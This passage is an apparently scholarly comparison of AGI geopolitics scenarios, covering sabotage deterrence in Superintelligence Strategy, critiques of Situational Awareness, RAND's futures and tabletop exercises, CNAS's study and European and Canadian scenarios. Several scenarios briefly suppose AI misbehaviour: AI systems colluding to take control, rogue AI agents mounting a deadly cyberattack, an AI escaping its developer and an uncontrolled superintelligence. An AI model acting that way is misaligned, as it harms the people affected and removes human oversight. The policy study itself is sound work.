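For the threat to deter, the rival has to detect a bid in time, be willing to act, and succeed. Let q be the chance that all three happen. Suppose that, compared with not trying, the bidder gains W if it wins and loses L if its project is sabotaged. The bidder is deterred if q is at least W/(W + L), because it then gains nothing on average from trying.

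With illustrative values of 10 for winning and 2 for the loss of the data centres (L), q must be at least 83 per cent for the threat to work. If detection, willingness and success are each 90 per cent likely, q is only 73 per cent and the threat fails. Each would have to be about 94 per cent likely. Nuclear retaliation does far more damage, so a much smaller chance of it is enough, about 1 per cent if L is 1,000.

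The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weakest here. A state that loses a data centre can build another, so sabotage must be almost certain to work if it is to deter that state, whereas even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. If sabotage could start a war, L would be higher and q could be lower. But the saboteur would suffer in that war too, so it would be less willing to act.

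Detection gets harder as AI development speeds up. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the figure of a tenfold acceleration, which would compress a decade of AI development into a year. At that rate, a month-old intelligence report would miss about ten months' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

As evidence that governments consider preventive attacks, Superintelligence Strategy notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, which suggests that governments may talk about prevention and then live with a rival's new weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence is a greater threat because it might remove a state's deterrent altogether, but leaders would have to believe that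 before anyone had demonstrated it.

Setting thresholds is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. A state would seek a monopoly with the same chips that make its economy competitive, so a rival must decide which data centres threaten its survival. The rival will attack ordinary businesses if it sets the threshold low, and may act too late if it sets it high. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and signalling intent among the open-ended problems that engineering alone cannot solve. They recommend escalation ladders that each side explains in advance, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what happens inside those data centres.

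These remedies are largely institutional, since they supply information and a shared definition of a violation. MAIM needs something like inspectors to support its threat, much as *AI 2040: Plan A* needed a realist threat to back up its inspectors. The governments in *AI 2040* have agreed to slow down, while those in *Superintelligence Strategy* keep competing and are held back only by fear of winning outright. A coder who looked only at the policies might miss this difference and find the two plans surprisingly similar.

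It is also somewhat unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues are describing, predicting or recommending. They claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they recommend measures to keep it stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by restating the first claim. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable, so capable states would probably threaten sabotage, and that the right measures could stabilise the situation. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the proposal for the temptation to sabotage, but it is less persuasive to someone who doubts that governments would see the danger in time or would risk a war over it. In the first of Root's games, both countries end up carrying out sabotage, whereas MAIM succeeds only if nobody has to carry out the threat.

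### The securitisation critique

Many readers objected less to Aschenbrenner's predictions than to his framing. Deogin illustrates securitisation by comparing two cases. If one country's coal plant kills ten people a year across the border, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb it, but if the same country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site seems a real possibility. The difference comes from what people have learned to treat as a matter of security, not from the number of deaths.

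Deogin relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who examined ten dangers that people have presented as threats to humanity, including nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. Sears found that great powers failed to deal with such a danger when they framed it as a matter of national survival rather than human survival. Deogin lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as cases where the human survival framing fully or partly succeeded.

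Deogin places *Situational Awareness* on the national side. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one unambiguously refers to the risk AI poses to humanity. Such counts indicate emphasis, but not what an author ultimately values. In a comment on the essay, Stephen Clare argues that Aschenbrenner treats American security as a means of protecting humanity's future. Deogin replies that the effects will be the same whatever the motive.

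Sears's cases do not settle the matter either. Governments may have managed to treat the ozone hole as a common problem because it was relatively easy to solve, and failed to do so with atomic energy because the military stakes were high. The difficulty of each problem would then partly explain how governments framed it. Both sides also claim nuclear non-proliferation, which Deogin counts as a partial success for the idea of common danger and Aschenbrenner counts as a success for American power.

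Clare mainly objects that Deogin treats the choice as one between narratives and leaves out incentives. If a state could win by breaking a treaty, a better narrative will not stop it. Deogin replies that this depends on a particular view of how states behave, and that defensive realism could lead to restraint. States that expect a race to end in a preventive war might prefer to keep the existing balance. A pause might be easier than nuclear disarmament was, because nobody has superintelligence yet. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not accept being second.

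The exchange therefore began as a constructivist critique but ends as an argument between offensive and defensive realism. Clare later agreed that Aschenbrenner dismisses cooperation too quickly. He still wanted Deogin to show that a national framing is more dangerous overall than trying to cooperate, which might fail or help authoritarian governments last.

Later criticism of AGI realism focuses on what an American lead could achieve. In the 1990s the United States was further ahead of its rivals than at almost any other time, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Leadership also depends on trade, respected institutions and allies who feel they benefit, and a policy of dominance can weaken all of these. According to power transition theory, war is most likely when a rising state challenges the leading one, so an open bid for permanent superiority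 might provoke the challenge it was meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner has a partial answer, which is that superintelligence might give a state far more control than the United States had in 1998, but this again depends on the technology.

Critics also want governments to be more selective about what they treat as a threat. Governments could restrict the release of the most dangerous models, or keep AI out of nuclear command, without treating every advance in a rival country as a threat to their security. They can also keep export controls while doing joint safety research, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in space in 1975 while restricting military technology.

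### Do such texts create the rivalry they describe?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the government project will come whether people like it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive". Deogin calls the essay "performative", meaning that it helps to bring about the world it describes. Officials would read that superintelligence decides everything and that China must not get it first, and they would begin a national project. China would see this and start its own, and Americans would then point to the Chinese project as proof that the essay was right.

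There is some reason to take this seriously. During the "missile gap" of the Cold War, American officials wrongly believed they were behind the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. Aschenbrenner himself compares the few hundred people who understand AI with Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, who did much to create nuclear weapons.

Strong evidence would have to link each stage to the next. It might show that officials had no view of a superintelligence race before they read the essay, that policy papers rely on the essay, and that Chinese documents justify new spending by quoting American talk of winning. If the Chinese documents instead cited American chips or export controls, the spending would be a response to American policy rather than to the essay.

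The public evidence mostly concerns the early stages. One commenter on Deogin's essay wrote that *Situational Awareness* had moved him strongly towards a national security approach, but that Deogin had since made him doubt it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project into the mainstream, and the commission made its recommendation to Congress within a year of his essay. But *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race in language similar to Aschenbrenner's. He could have influenced the article, or both writers may have drawn on the vocabulary of the Cold War.

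Those who reply that the rivalry came before *Situational Awareness* have a good case about rivalry in general. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips when Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, and he discusses the controls. Deogin accepts that governments had already treated AI as a technology of national supremacy. The essay can't have caused any of this, but it may have extended the rivalry to superintelligence and made a pause seem less realistic.

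Policy since 2024 also counts against the simplest version of the claim. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of the forecasts he attached dates to, finds that his expectations for computing and energy have held up better than those for political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls are the opposite of the security response he predicted. American leaders have adopted some of the essay's language but have not built the government project he expected to follow. Either the essay was less influential than Deogin feared, or officials can believe in a decisive race and still put commerce first.

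*Superintelligence Strategy* could have the opposite effect. If American officials believe that China would sabotage a bid for dominance, they may never make one, and no sabotage will occur. But none would occur if China had never intended it either, so a decade without sabotage would not show whether the warning was right.

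## What do the RAND and CNAS studies and exercises assume about states?

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. each argue from a different account of how states behave. Analysts at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) mostly avoid choosing one. They compare several futures, or give players a crisis and record their advice. A coder therefore has to look for assumptions that stay the same across the futures or exercises.

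### How RAND built its eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. They reviewed the literature, drafted a few scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and revised them into the final eight. They looked for the futures with the greatest impact, including unlikely ones, and offer none as a prediction.

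The method draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which analysts list the assumptions behind a plan and watch for signs that one of them is failing. Each future is a short story followed by a discussion of what would have to be true for it to happen, so a coder doesn't have to infer the premises from the plot.

Pavel and colleagues sort the futures by how centralised AGI development is (several actors race closely, or one leads) and by who gains power as a result.

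| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to rivals | The New '90s: the American government controls the most advanced AGI |
| American adversaries | Cold War 2: China reaches rough parity with the United States | Authoritarian Advantage: China makes better use of AGI and exports its surveillance systems |
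| Neither | The Wild Frontier: cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | The AGI Coup: AI systems collude and take control |
| No one, because development halts | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears permanent decline and turns to force |

The eight futures draw on several theories. In the coalition of democracies, allies share research and open their markets to one another, as liberals would expect, while treating China and Russia as realists would. In Authoritarian Advantage, the form of government decides who wins. AGI gives a dictator the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold, while privacy laws and public consultation slow democracies down. A structural realist would leave out these differences between governments. In The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup, states lose their power altogether, so theories about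 how states treat one another explain little about either scenario.

### Three futures on the seven questions

| Question | Cold War 2 | The New '90s | The Corked Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | Two states, because few others can afford AGI: realist | The American government, in close partnership with companies: mixed | Governments, through a treaty: mixed |
| 2. What do states want? | A secure balance, and influence abroad: realist | Leadership, for the United States; no answer for its rivals | Safety from accidents, and an edge over the rival: mixed |
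| 3. Do they count gains relatively? | Yes: realist | Yes: realist | Yes: realist |
| 4. What does a lead bring? | Alarm, so each tries to deny it to the other: defensive realist | Growth, military strength and control over who gets AGI: offensive realist | Military dominance, and so a temptation to break the treaty: realist |
| 5. Does a rival's type of government matter? | Very little: structural realist | Unanswered | No, since both governments cheat: structural realist |
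| 6. What makes an agreement hold? | There is little room for one: realist | American control of the technology: realist | Monitoring, which is patchy: institutionalist |
| 7. What prevents war? | A precarious balance: defensive realist | American superiority: offensive realist | Fear of the technology, for the time being: mixed |

Cold War 2 is the most consistently realist of the three. Neither government feels it can let the other gain an advantage. Each tries to keep AGI research and resources from the other, but both end up with roughly equivalent systems. The danger comes more from error than from ambition, because automated drones and submarines operate near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a misread move could start a war. Pavel and colleagues suggest that Track Two diplomacy (talks between experts outside government) and more openness about AGI development could reduce this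 danger. An institutionalist would welcome both suggestions, and so could a defensive realist who worries about misperception.

In The New '90s, AI favours attackers because it is much better at finding computer security flaws than at fixing them. The American government therefore takes direct control instead of letting the technology spread, and it decides who gets access and on what terms. Other countries are more than a year behind the United States in creating AGI and several years behind in using it.

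The New '90s leaves out how China reacts while it is falling behind. Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries end up too weak to challenge it. But in Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing American lead, supported by chip controls, pushes China towards military action, much as economic pressure pushed Japan towards Pearl Harbor. The two futures start from nearly the same position and differ in whether China acts before it is too late. The New '90s therefore needs a further assumption, for example that China notices the gap too late or prefers decline to war. The history of the 1990s doesn't supply one, because the United States was left without an equal when the Soviet Union collapsed. Pavel and colleagues admit that the historical analogies are weaker for this future.

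The Corked Bottle is the hardest to classify. After an AI accident, the United States and China sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centres. Both governments then secretly evade it. Each watches the other for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual growth that might reveal a hidden programme.

An institutionalist would blame the patchy monitoring. As in the simple treaty game, a low chance of detection can make cheating worthwhile even for states with no special hostility. A realist would point to the comment that the "fundamental geopolitical rivalry is unaltered by the technology". Which explanation is right depends on whether the two governments would still cheat if inspectors could see every data centre, and the future doesn't specify this. The treaty still slows both programmes and helps keep AGI away from terrorists and other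 non-state actors, which fits Keohane and Martin's modest claim for institutions.

### What the axes count as an outcome

Pavel and colleagues measure every story's outcome on the second axis in the same way, defining American empowerment as a relative increase in national power. They also consider an end state in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, but give it no separate column because such gains often favour one side. This decision builds an assumption of relative gains into the framework that all the stories share.

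Suppose, with invented numbers, that American power stands at 100 and Chinese power at 70, and that AGI raises them to 200 and 190. An analyst who counts absolute gains would call this a success for both countries, whose people may be healthier and richer. On RAND's axis it is a gain for America's adversaries, because the American lead has shrunk from 30 to 10. This is why Cold War 2 is in the adversaries' row, although AGI transforms both societies and neither state defeats the other.

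An axis of final outcomes also leaves out how the prospect of AGI changes states' behavior. In the two halted futures, AGI by definition has no impact on geopolitics because it never arrives. Yet its prospect affects how states behave in both. In one, both powers sign a treaty and break it, and the other includes a threat of war over Taiwan.

None of the eight futures has the United States and China making an agreement and keeping it. Allies cooperate successfully against someone else, but rivals sign a treaty that both evade. The interviewees had seen a more hopeful draft, The New Renaissance, in which AGI development continues under strict controls and brings an age of discovery. Some favoured a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Others thought this could not succeed and preferred permanent American leadership with trusted partners. The experts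 were generally sceptical of international governance and said cooperation would probably fail if Washington and Beijing did not trust each other.

An earlier RAND paper, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), described four futures, divided by who controls AI. In one, governments, companies and universities from many countries form a consortium that pools money and computing power and sets common standards, which leads to a healthy AI sector. RAND's 2025 scenarios include no similar consortium. The omission may reflect what the interviewees found most important, as Pavel and colleagues explain, or the decision to concentrate on extreme outcomes. It isn't enough to conclude that RAND's analysts had stopped believing in cooperation.

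The yardstick also has a practical defence, which is that Pavel and colleagues write for American policymakers, who want to know how the United States would fare. They also report that experts disliked treating the outcome as simply the United States winning or losing, and they added futures in which nobody wins. But a reader who uses the set to think about policy will look for ways to move from one column or row to another, and none of those moves makes both countries better off.

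### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND also studies AGI through tabletop exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that Washington will probably make policy in response to crises instead of in advance. The exercises are meant to show what officials would wish they had prepared.

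Ten to 16 people take part in each two-hour exercise. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world whose politics and foreign relations are otherwise much like today's. The players hear about the crisis and recommend a response, then advise again in a second turn after the situation changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players' advice depends on, which capabilities they want, and which plans they wish already existed.

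Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the runs averaged 13 or 14 players. For three of these scenarios, the table separates what the designers decided from what the players recommended.

| Scenario | Runs | What the designers decided | What the players recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; then an American company claims to have AGI and asks for government support | Better knowledge of AI progress at home and abroad, and a framework for working with AI companies; they disagreed over racing |
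| Robot Insurgency | 4, with 50 players | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles; then rogue AI agents turn out to be responsible | Faster attribution of attacks, backup systems for infrastructure, and a back channel to China |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 players | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning first, then better monitoring of proliferation |

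Two Moonshots takes the race as a premise. Players learn in the first briefing that China has started such a programme, so they can't debate whether it would. They choose how to respond, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that the players were divided. Those who thought that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, some of which could destabilise relations with China, and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures.

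Beliefs about safety divided the players as well. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. All the players faced the same China and the same crisis, so their disagreement owed much to their beliefs about the technology. This supports the earlier conclusion that a preference for racing is weak evidence of a realist view of states. However, some players may have chosen a policy first and then adopted the belief about the technology that justified it.

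In Robot Insurgency, players' view of China changed even more sharply. In the first turn, nobody knew who was behind the attack. Players said that if it was China, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, China would be welcome in a coalition against them. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would have to work together quickly to lock down their networks. The players recognised that they could not both mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres.

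Once the designers revealed that the attackers were AI agents, players in all four runs called for international cooperation that included China. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before such a crisis, as an institutionalist would advise. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is the kind of arrangement the players had asked for more than a year earlier. But the same players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was distracted. They expected a rival to cooperate against the AI and exploit American weakness, possibly at the same time.

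Of the 50 players who made these choices in Smith and colleagues' exercises, only 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One run had 11 analysts and one official. The results are therefore evidence of what American policy specialists would advise, with some input from people who have held government posts.

The opening briefing of Viral Uplift describes a harsh, self-help world in which several states and other groups are already trying to acquire AI-designed biological weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended on questions such as whether AI merely makes biological threats worse or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest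 priority, early warning of outbreaks, protects the United States whatever other countries do, so a coder can infer almost nothing from it about how the players expect states to behave.

### When every player is an American official

In these exercises, the designers decide what China does, and the players decide how the United States should respond. This leaves out much of what theories of international relations are about.

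Suppose the players in Robot Insurgency respond to the first attack by sending ships towards Taiwan. In a game with a Chinese team, that team might take the ships for the start of an invasion and put its missile forces on alert, creating a security dilemma that neither side wanted. In the Day After format, the second briefing reports a rogue AI as planned, and the players never find out how Beijing interpreted their move. They may well discuss the risk, but no one in the exercise has a reason to fear them.

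The format can't test institutionalism either, because its two turns are set only a week apart, which leaves no time to build a reputation or punish a betrayal. Players can recommend a treaty, but no other state can refuse it. Constructivists would add that the players start with today's rivalry and have only a fictional week to change it. The format can record American players' views on cooperation without showing cooperation succeed or break down.

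This trade-off is reasonable for RAND's stated purpose. Smith and colleagues want to find gaps in American preparedness, and a short exercise that needs no preparation can reach many busy people. Having Americans play a Chinese team would also introduce distortions. But it would be a mistake to cite a Day After exercise as evidence that China would race, or that it would help.

### Disagreement inside RAND

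Other RAND analysts reject organising US policy around getting to AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is a serious danger to American security, and that it is driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage. They would make the country's AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt, and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could survive the arrival of AGI wherever it happened first. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

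The name recalls nuclear strategy, in which a country that can survive an attack and retaliate has less need to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry, and their reasoning is close to textbook defensive realism.

The race game used earlier shows what the strategy could achieve. When the payoff for racing alone was 4, each government raced whatever it expected the other to do. Suppose both become resilient, which lowers that payoff to 2.5 and raises the payoff for holding back against a racer from 0 to 0.5. Each government should then hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

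If only the United States becomes resilient, however, both still race. America can gain 4 by racing alone against a vulnerable China, and China has to expect it to try. Resilience would calm the rivalry only if each side accepted the other's, as the superpowers more or less came to accept each other's missile submarines. American resilience alone would protect the United States but do little to reassure anyone else. This doesn't refute Frelinger and Mueller, who don't promise to end the race.

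Rideout and *Superintelligence Strategy* would also give opposite advice about how well to protect AI infrastructure, although both are broadly defensive realist and look back to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on each side being able to sabotage the other's AI projects, and in the worked example sabotage had to be at least 83 per cent likely to succeed. Every improvement in resilience makes sabotage less likely to succeed.

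There is a wider disagreement in the papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned in 2025, over whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Most of the literature treats speed as a danger, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity" that faster AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. One possible reason, familiar from Jervis, is that governments that cannot tell how close a rival is to AGI tend to prepare for the worst, and a shorter period of doubt would give them less time to act on their fears.

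Speed would help if both states turn out to have similar systems, or if AGI proves less decisive than they feared, because they could then relax. But if one of them has a decisive lead, the other would learn that its fears were justified, perhaps with a few weeks left to respond. Faster development also leaves less time to test systems and set up inspections. Kreps's claim is therefore more convincing to someone who doubts that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage than to someone who expects it.

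RAND's analysts have also changed their minds about the technology. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues wrote that computing power was widely available and that AI lacked the chokepoints that make nuclear non-proliferation possible. They concluded that governments could not contain AI and should concentrate on limiting the harm. By 2025 four of the same eight authors treated export controls on chips as a way to decide how many countries could develop AGI. A policy of denying AGI to a rival makes sense only if someone can enforce it, so they could take American dominance more seriously in the later report without changing their view of states.

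Root's games, in which the outcome depends on which risks he includes, also come from RAND, as does *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026). In that paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues want to turn polarised arguments about AGI into concrete strategies, supported by a security architecture that keeps competing states stable enough. Joel Predd also worked on both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency and helped to edit the Perry World House papers, so having separate teams can't fully explain the variety. Nobody can fairly attribute one theory of international relations to RAND, but most of these works address the question of what the United States should do about a rival it cannot control.

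### Superpowers and AGI

CNAS published its main study of the subject, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, in August 2026. Stokes, a former White House official who works on Indo-Pacific security at the think tank, stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what would follow for the United States and China. The premises are his, since CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy (CNAS 2025).

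Stokes doubts that China is racing to build AGI, which most of the other scenarios take for granted. He examines China through four lenses and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches to AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, he finds, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the General Secretary decides to join the race by mid-2026.

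He then describes five routes by which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- the political effects that follow from all this.

A state can also lose power by some of these routes. Stokes argues that having AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases it might fail to turn AGI into power. This judgement about technology and organisation implies that AGI is worth less to a state, but it doesn't assume that governments are any more benign.

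Governments' choices depend on how close each state is to AGI. Stokes distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it and the other doesn't, or both have it. A realist would expect the most danger when one state is about to pull ahead or has just done so. But Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. The players in Two Moonshots faced a version of this problem when a company claimed to have AGI and they had no quick way to check. Governments need to be able to tell when a state is on the verge of AGI if they plan to act when a rival reaches that point or have promised to stop there themselves.

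| Question | *Superpowers and AGI* |
|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | Mainly two governments, with companies and domestic politics behind them: mostly realist |
| 2. What do states want? | Wealth, power and influence: mixed |
| 3. Do they count gains relatively? | Yes, the study asks which of the two gains or loses power: realist |
| 4. What does a lead bring? | Power only if the state can put AGI to use, and possibly sabotage by the other: defensive realist |
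| 5. Does a rival's type of government matter? | Yes, in the contest to supply other countries with technology: liberal in the broad sense |
| 6. What makes an agreement hold? | Regular talks help, but rivalry limits them: mixed |
| 7. What prevents war? | Diplomacy and better tracking of AGI, with plans for intervention in reserve: mixed |

Realism is the most common assumption but falls short of a majority. Stokes thinks rivalry and the need for coordination will always be in tension, and that policymakers should manage that tension without expecting to resolve it. His nine recommendations reflect this. He wants AGI on the agenda in diplomatic channels with allies and with China. He also wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI development, to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene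 to stop a Chinese AGI project.

These recommendations are compatible, as Cold War arms control showed, but they are in some tension with Stokes's doubts about dominance. If AGI might bring its owner only modest power, stopping China from getting it would rarely be worth a war. Stokes could answer that nobody knows yet how much power it would bring, and that an exercise takes few resources and lets people think through a decision with serious consequences before anyone has to make it in a hurry.

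Stokes recommends the exercise, but TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the study as advice to bomb. The passages it quotes describe options from sabotage and cyberattack to missiles, and Stokes calls missiles the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. He writes of sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which would also cover a Chinese attack on American data centres.

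Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in a Communist Party newspaper, goes further. It calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and treats Stokes's White House career as a sign that the idea could become policy. The newspaper has its own reasons to sound alarmed, so the editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think. It is still a small example of the mechanism Jervis described, because a Chinese outlet reported an American analyst's proposal to study a contingency as preparation for an attack. If Chinese officials read the study the same way, the talks that Stokes also recommends would be harder to begin.

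CNAS could run such an exercise, since its Gaming Lab designs unclassified wargames, strategy games and structured exercises with experts. A search found no published CNAS exercise on AGI, so there are no players' choices to code, though an unpublished exercise may have taken place. If CNAS or the government tests an intervention against a Chinese AGI project, the most useful design would include a team that plays Beijing and can retaliate.

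## Do scenarios written in Europe and Canada assume something different?

Most of the works discussed so far are about what the United States should do about a rival. Three works from outside the American institutes and the Bay Area do not start from that question. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents the Brussels think tank's *Advanced AI possible futures*, gives Europe a role in each scenario. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran with the Canadian government. *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise that began in 2018 and was developed mainly at Oxford and Cambridge, has teams for both the United States and China.

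These works are not independent of the American ones, or of each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advised the Brussels team, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and Jeff Alstott of RAND. In the Brussels scenario "Arms race", Chinese intelligence delays stealing American model weights because it expects only one chance, much as in *AI 2027*. Where the works agree, they may simply have influenced one another.

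### What makes states race?

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed implausible or of little use to policymakers, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with some 20 outside experts. It ended up with five scenarios, each with two possible endings, and did not assign probabilities to them.

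Three of the nine factors directly concern states:

- whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
- whether both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive strategic advantage
- whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI.

The Centre's most revealing premise is its rule excluding any combination in which the two governments run such projects while AI can't yet triple the pace of AI research. It reasons that AI would probably not become that high a security priority without those gains. The rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. A race for a modest advantage would be the clearest sign that governments cared about relative gains or deeply distrusted each other, and the rule excludes it from the scenarios. In "Plateau",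 where AI progress slows, talk of an arms race fades because officials no longer expect a decisive military edge.

An offensive realist could object that great powers also compete for small advantages, and that Washington restricted China's access to chips long before AI could automate research. The Centre could reply that export controls are a much smaller step than two national projects that might each cost more than $10 billion.

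The Canadian workshop also started from technology. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The organisers had combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). They chose five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme and neglected risks over likely ones.

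| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse by criminals and terrorists, and cheap autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI | Sudden shifts in power between countries, and dependence on unreliable systems |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War through miscalculation |
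| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | The end of human power, or of humanity |

None of the three variables describes what governments want or whether they trust each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the geopolitical context among the factors their scenarios mostly leave out. The scenarios therefore can't show how the superpowers would handle the same technology if their relationship were friendlier or more hostile.

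Precarious Precipice argues that a country that is slow to adopt AI falls behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. One that adopts it too quickly may come to depend on systems that fail together, or let machines take over decisions that people should make. Every government might prefer a moderate pace, but none can keep to it while the others speed up. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments need common limits. The fear of falling behind is a concern with relative gains, and the proposed solution is institutionalist.

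### What can a smaller power do?

In the Brussels scenarios Europe usually reacts to what others have done.

| Scenario | What Washington and Beijing do | What happens to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Fight a trade war, but stop treating AI as decisive | One of its companies nearly catches up with the leaders |
| Big AI | The United States restricts open models, while China lacks chips | It builds a competitive company in one ending; in the other, American firms suspend their services there |
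| Diplomacy | Restrict the release of stronger models after an AI escapes its developer's control | It gives 35 per cent of the computing power in its new AI centres to safety research |
| Arms race | Run secret national projects and clash over Taiwan | It loses sales of chip-making equipment to China; in one ending it becomes a mediator and inspector |
| Take-off | Back their leading AI companies | It gives up on a champion of its own and moves closer to China |

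Many of Europe's losses come from its ally, the United States. In "Arms race", Washington blocks European sales of chip-making tools and spare parts to China without warning Brussels. When the President of the European Commission publicly hints at the secret American project, the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe. In "Take-off", a Chinese company consults European policymakers before releasing powerful open models, and the policymakers prefer the risks of openness to American dominance.

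A structural realist would expect a strong state to use its advantages over weaker ones, whatever their form of government, and the weaker ones to look for a counterweight. This differs from Aschenbrenner's democratic coalition and from the RAND future in which democracies share AGI. It contradicts the assumption that democracies will be content to depend on a democratic superpower, but it is compatible with democratic peace theory, because nobody expects Europe and America to fight.

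Europe has the most influence in the ending called "Multipolar world". China blockades Taiwan and hints at nuclear war unless the United States halts its secret AI work. The United States agrees to pause some military programmes if China does the same, but neither can check that the other has complied. The European Union and several neutral countries then help station auditors in data centres and chip factories. After each new dispute, the superpowers reluctantly give the monitors more authority. The Europeans eventually argue that they can't monitor what they don't understand, and win consent to develop advanced AI themselves under joint American and Chinese supervision.

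In this ending, Europe gains power by supplying the information that institutionalists say rivals need to cooperate. But a nuclear threat led the rivals to negotiate. The Centre had originally assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, and it added this ending after outside experts suggested that states might act with more restraint.

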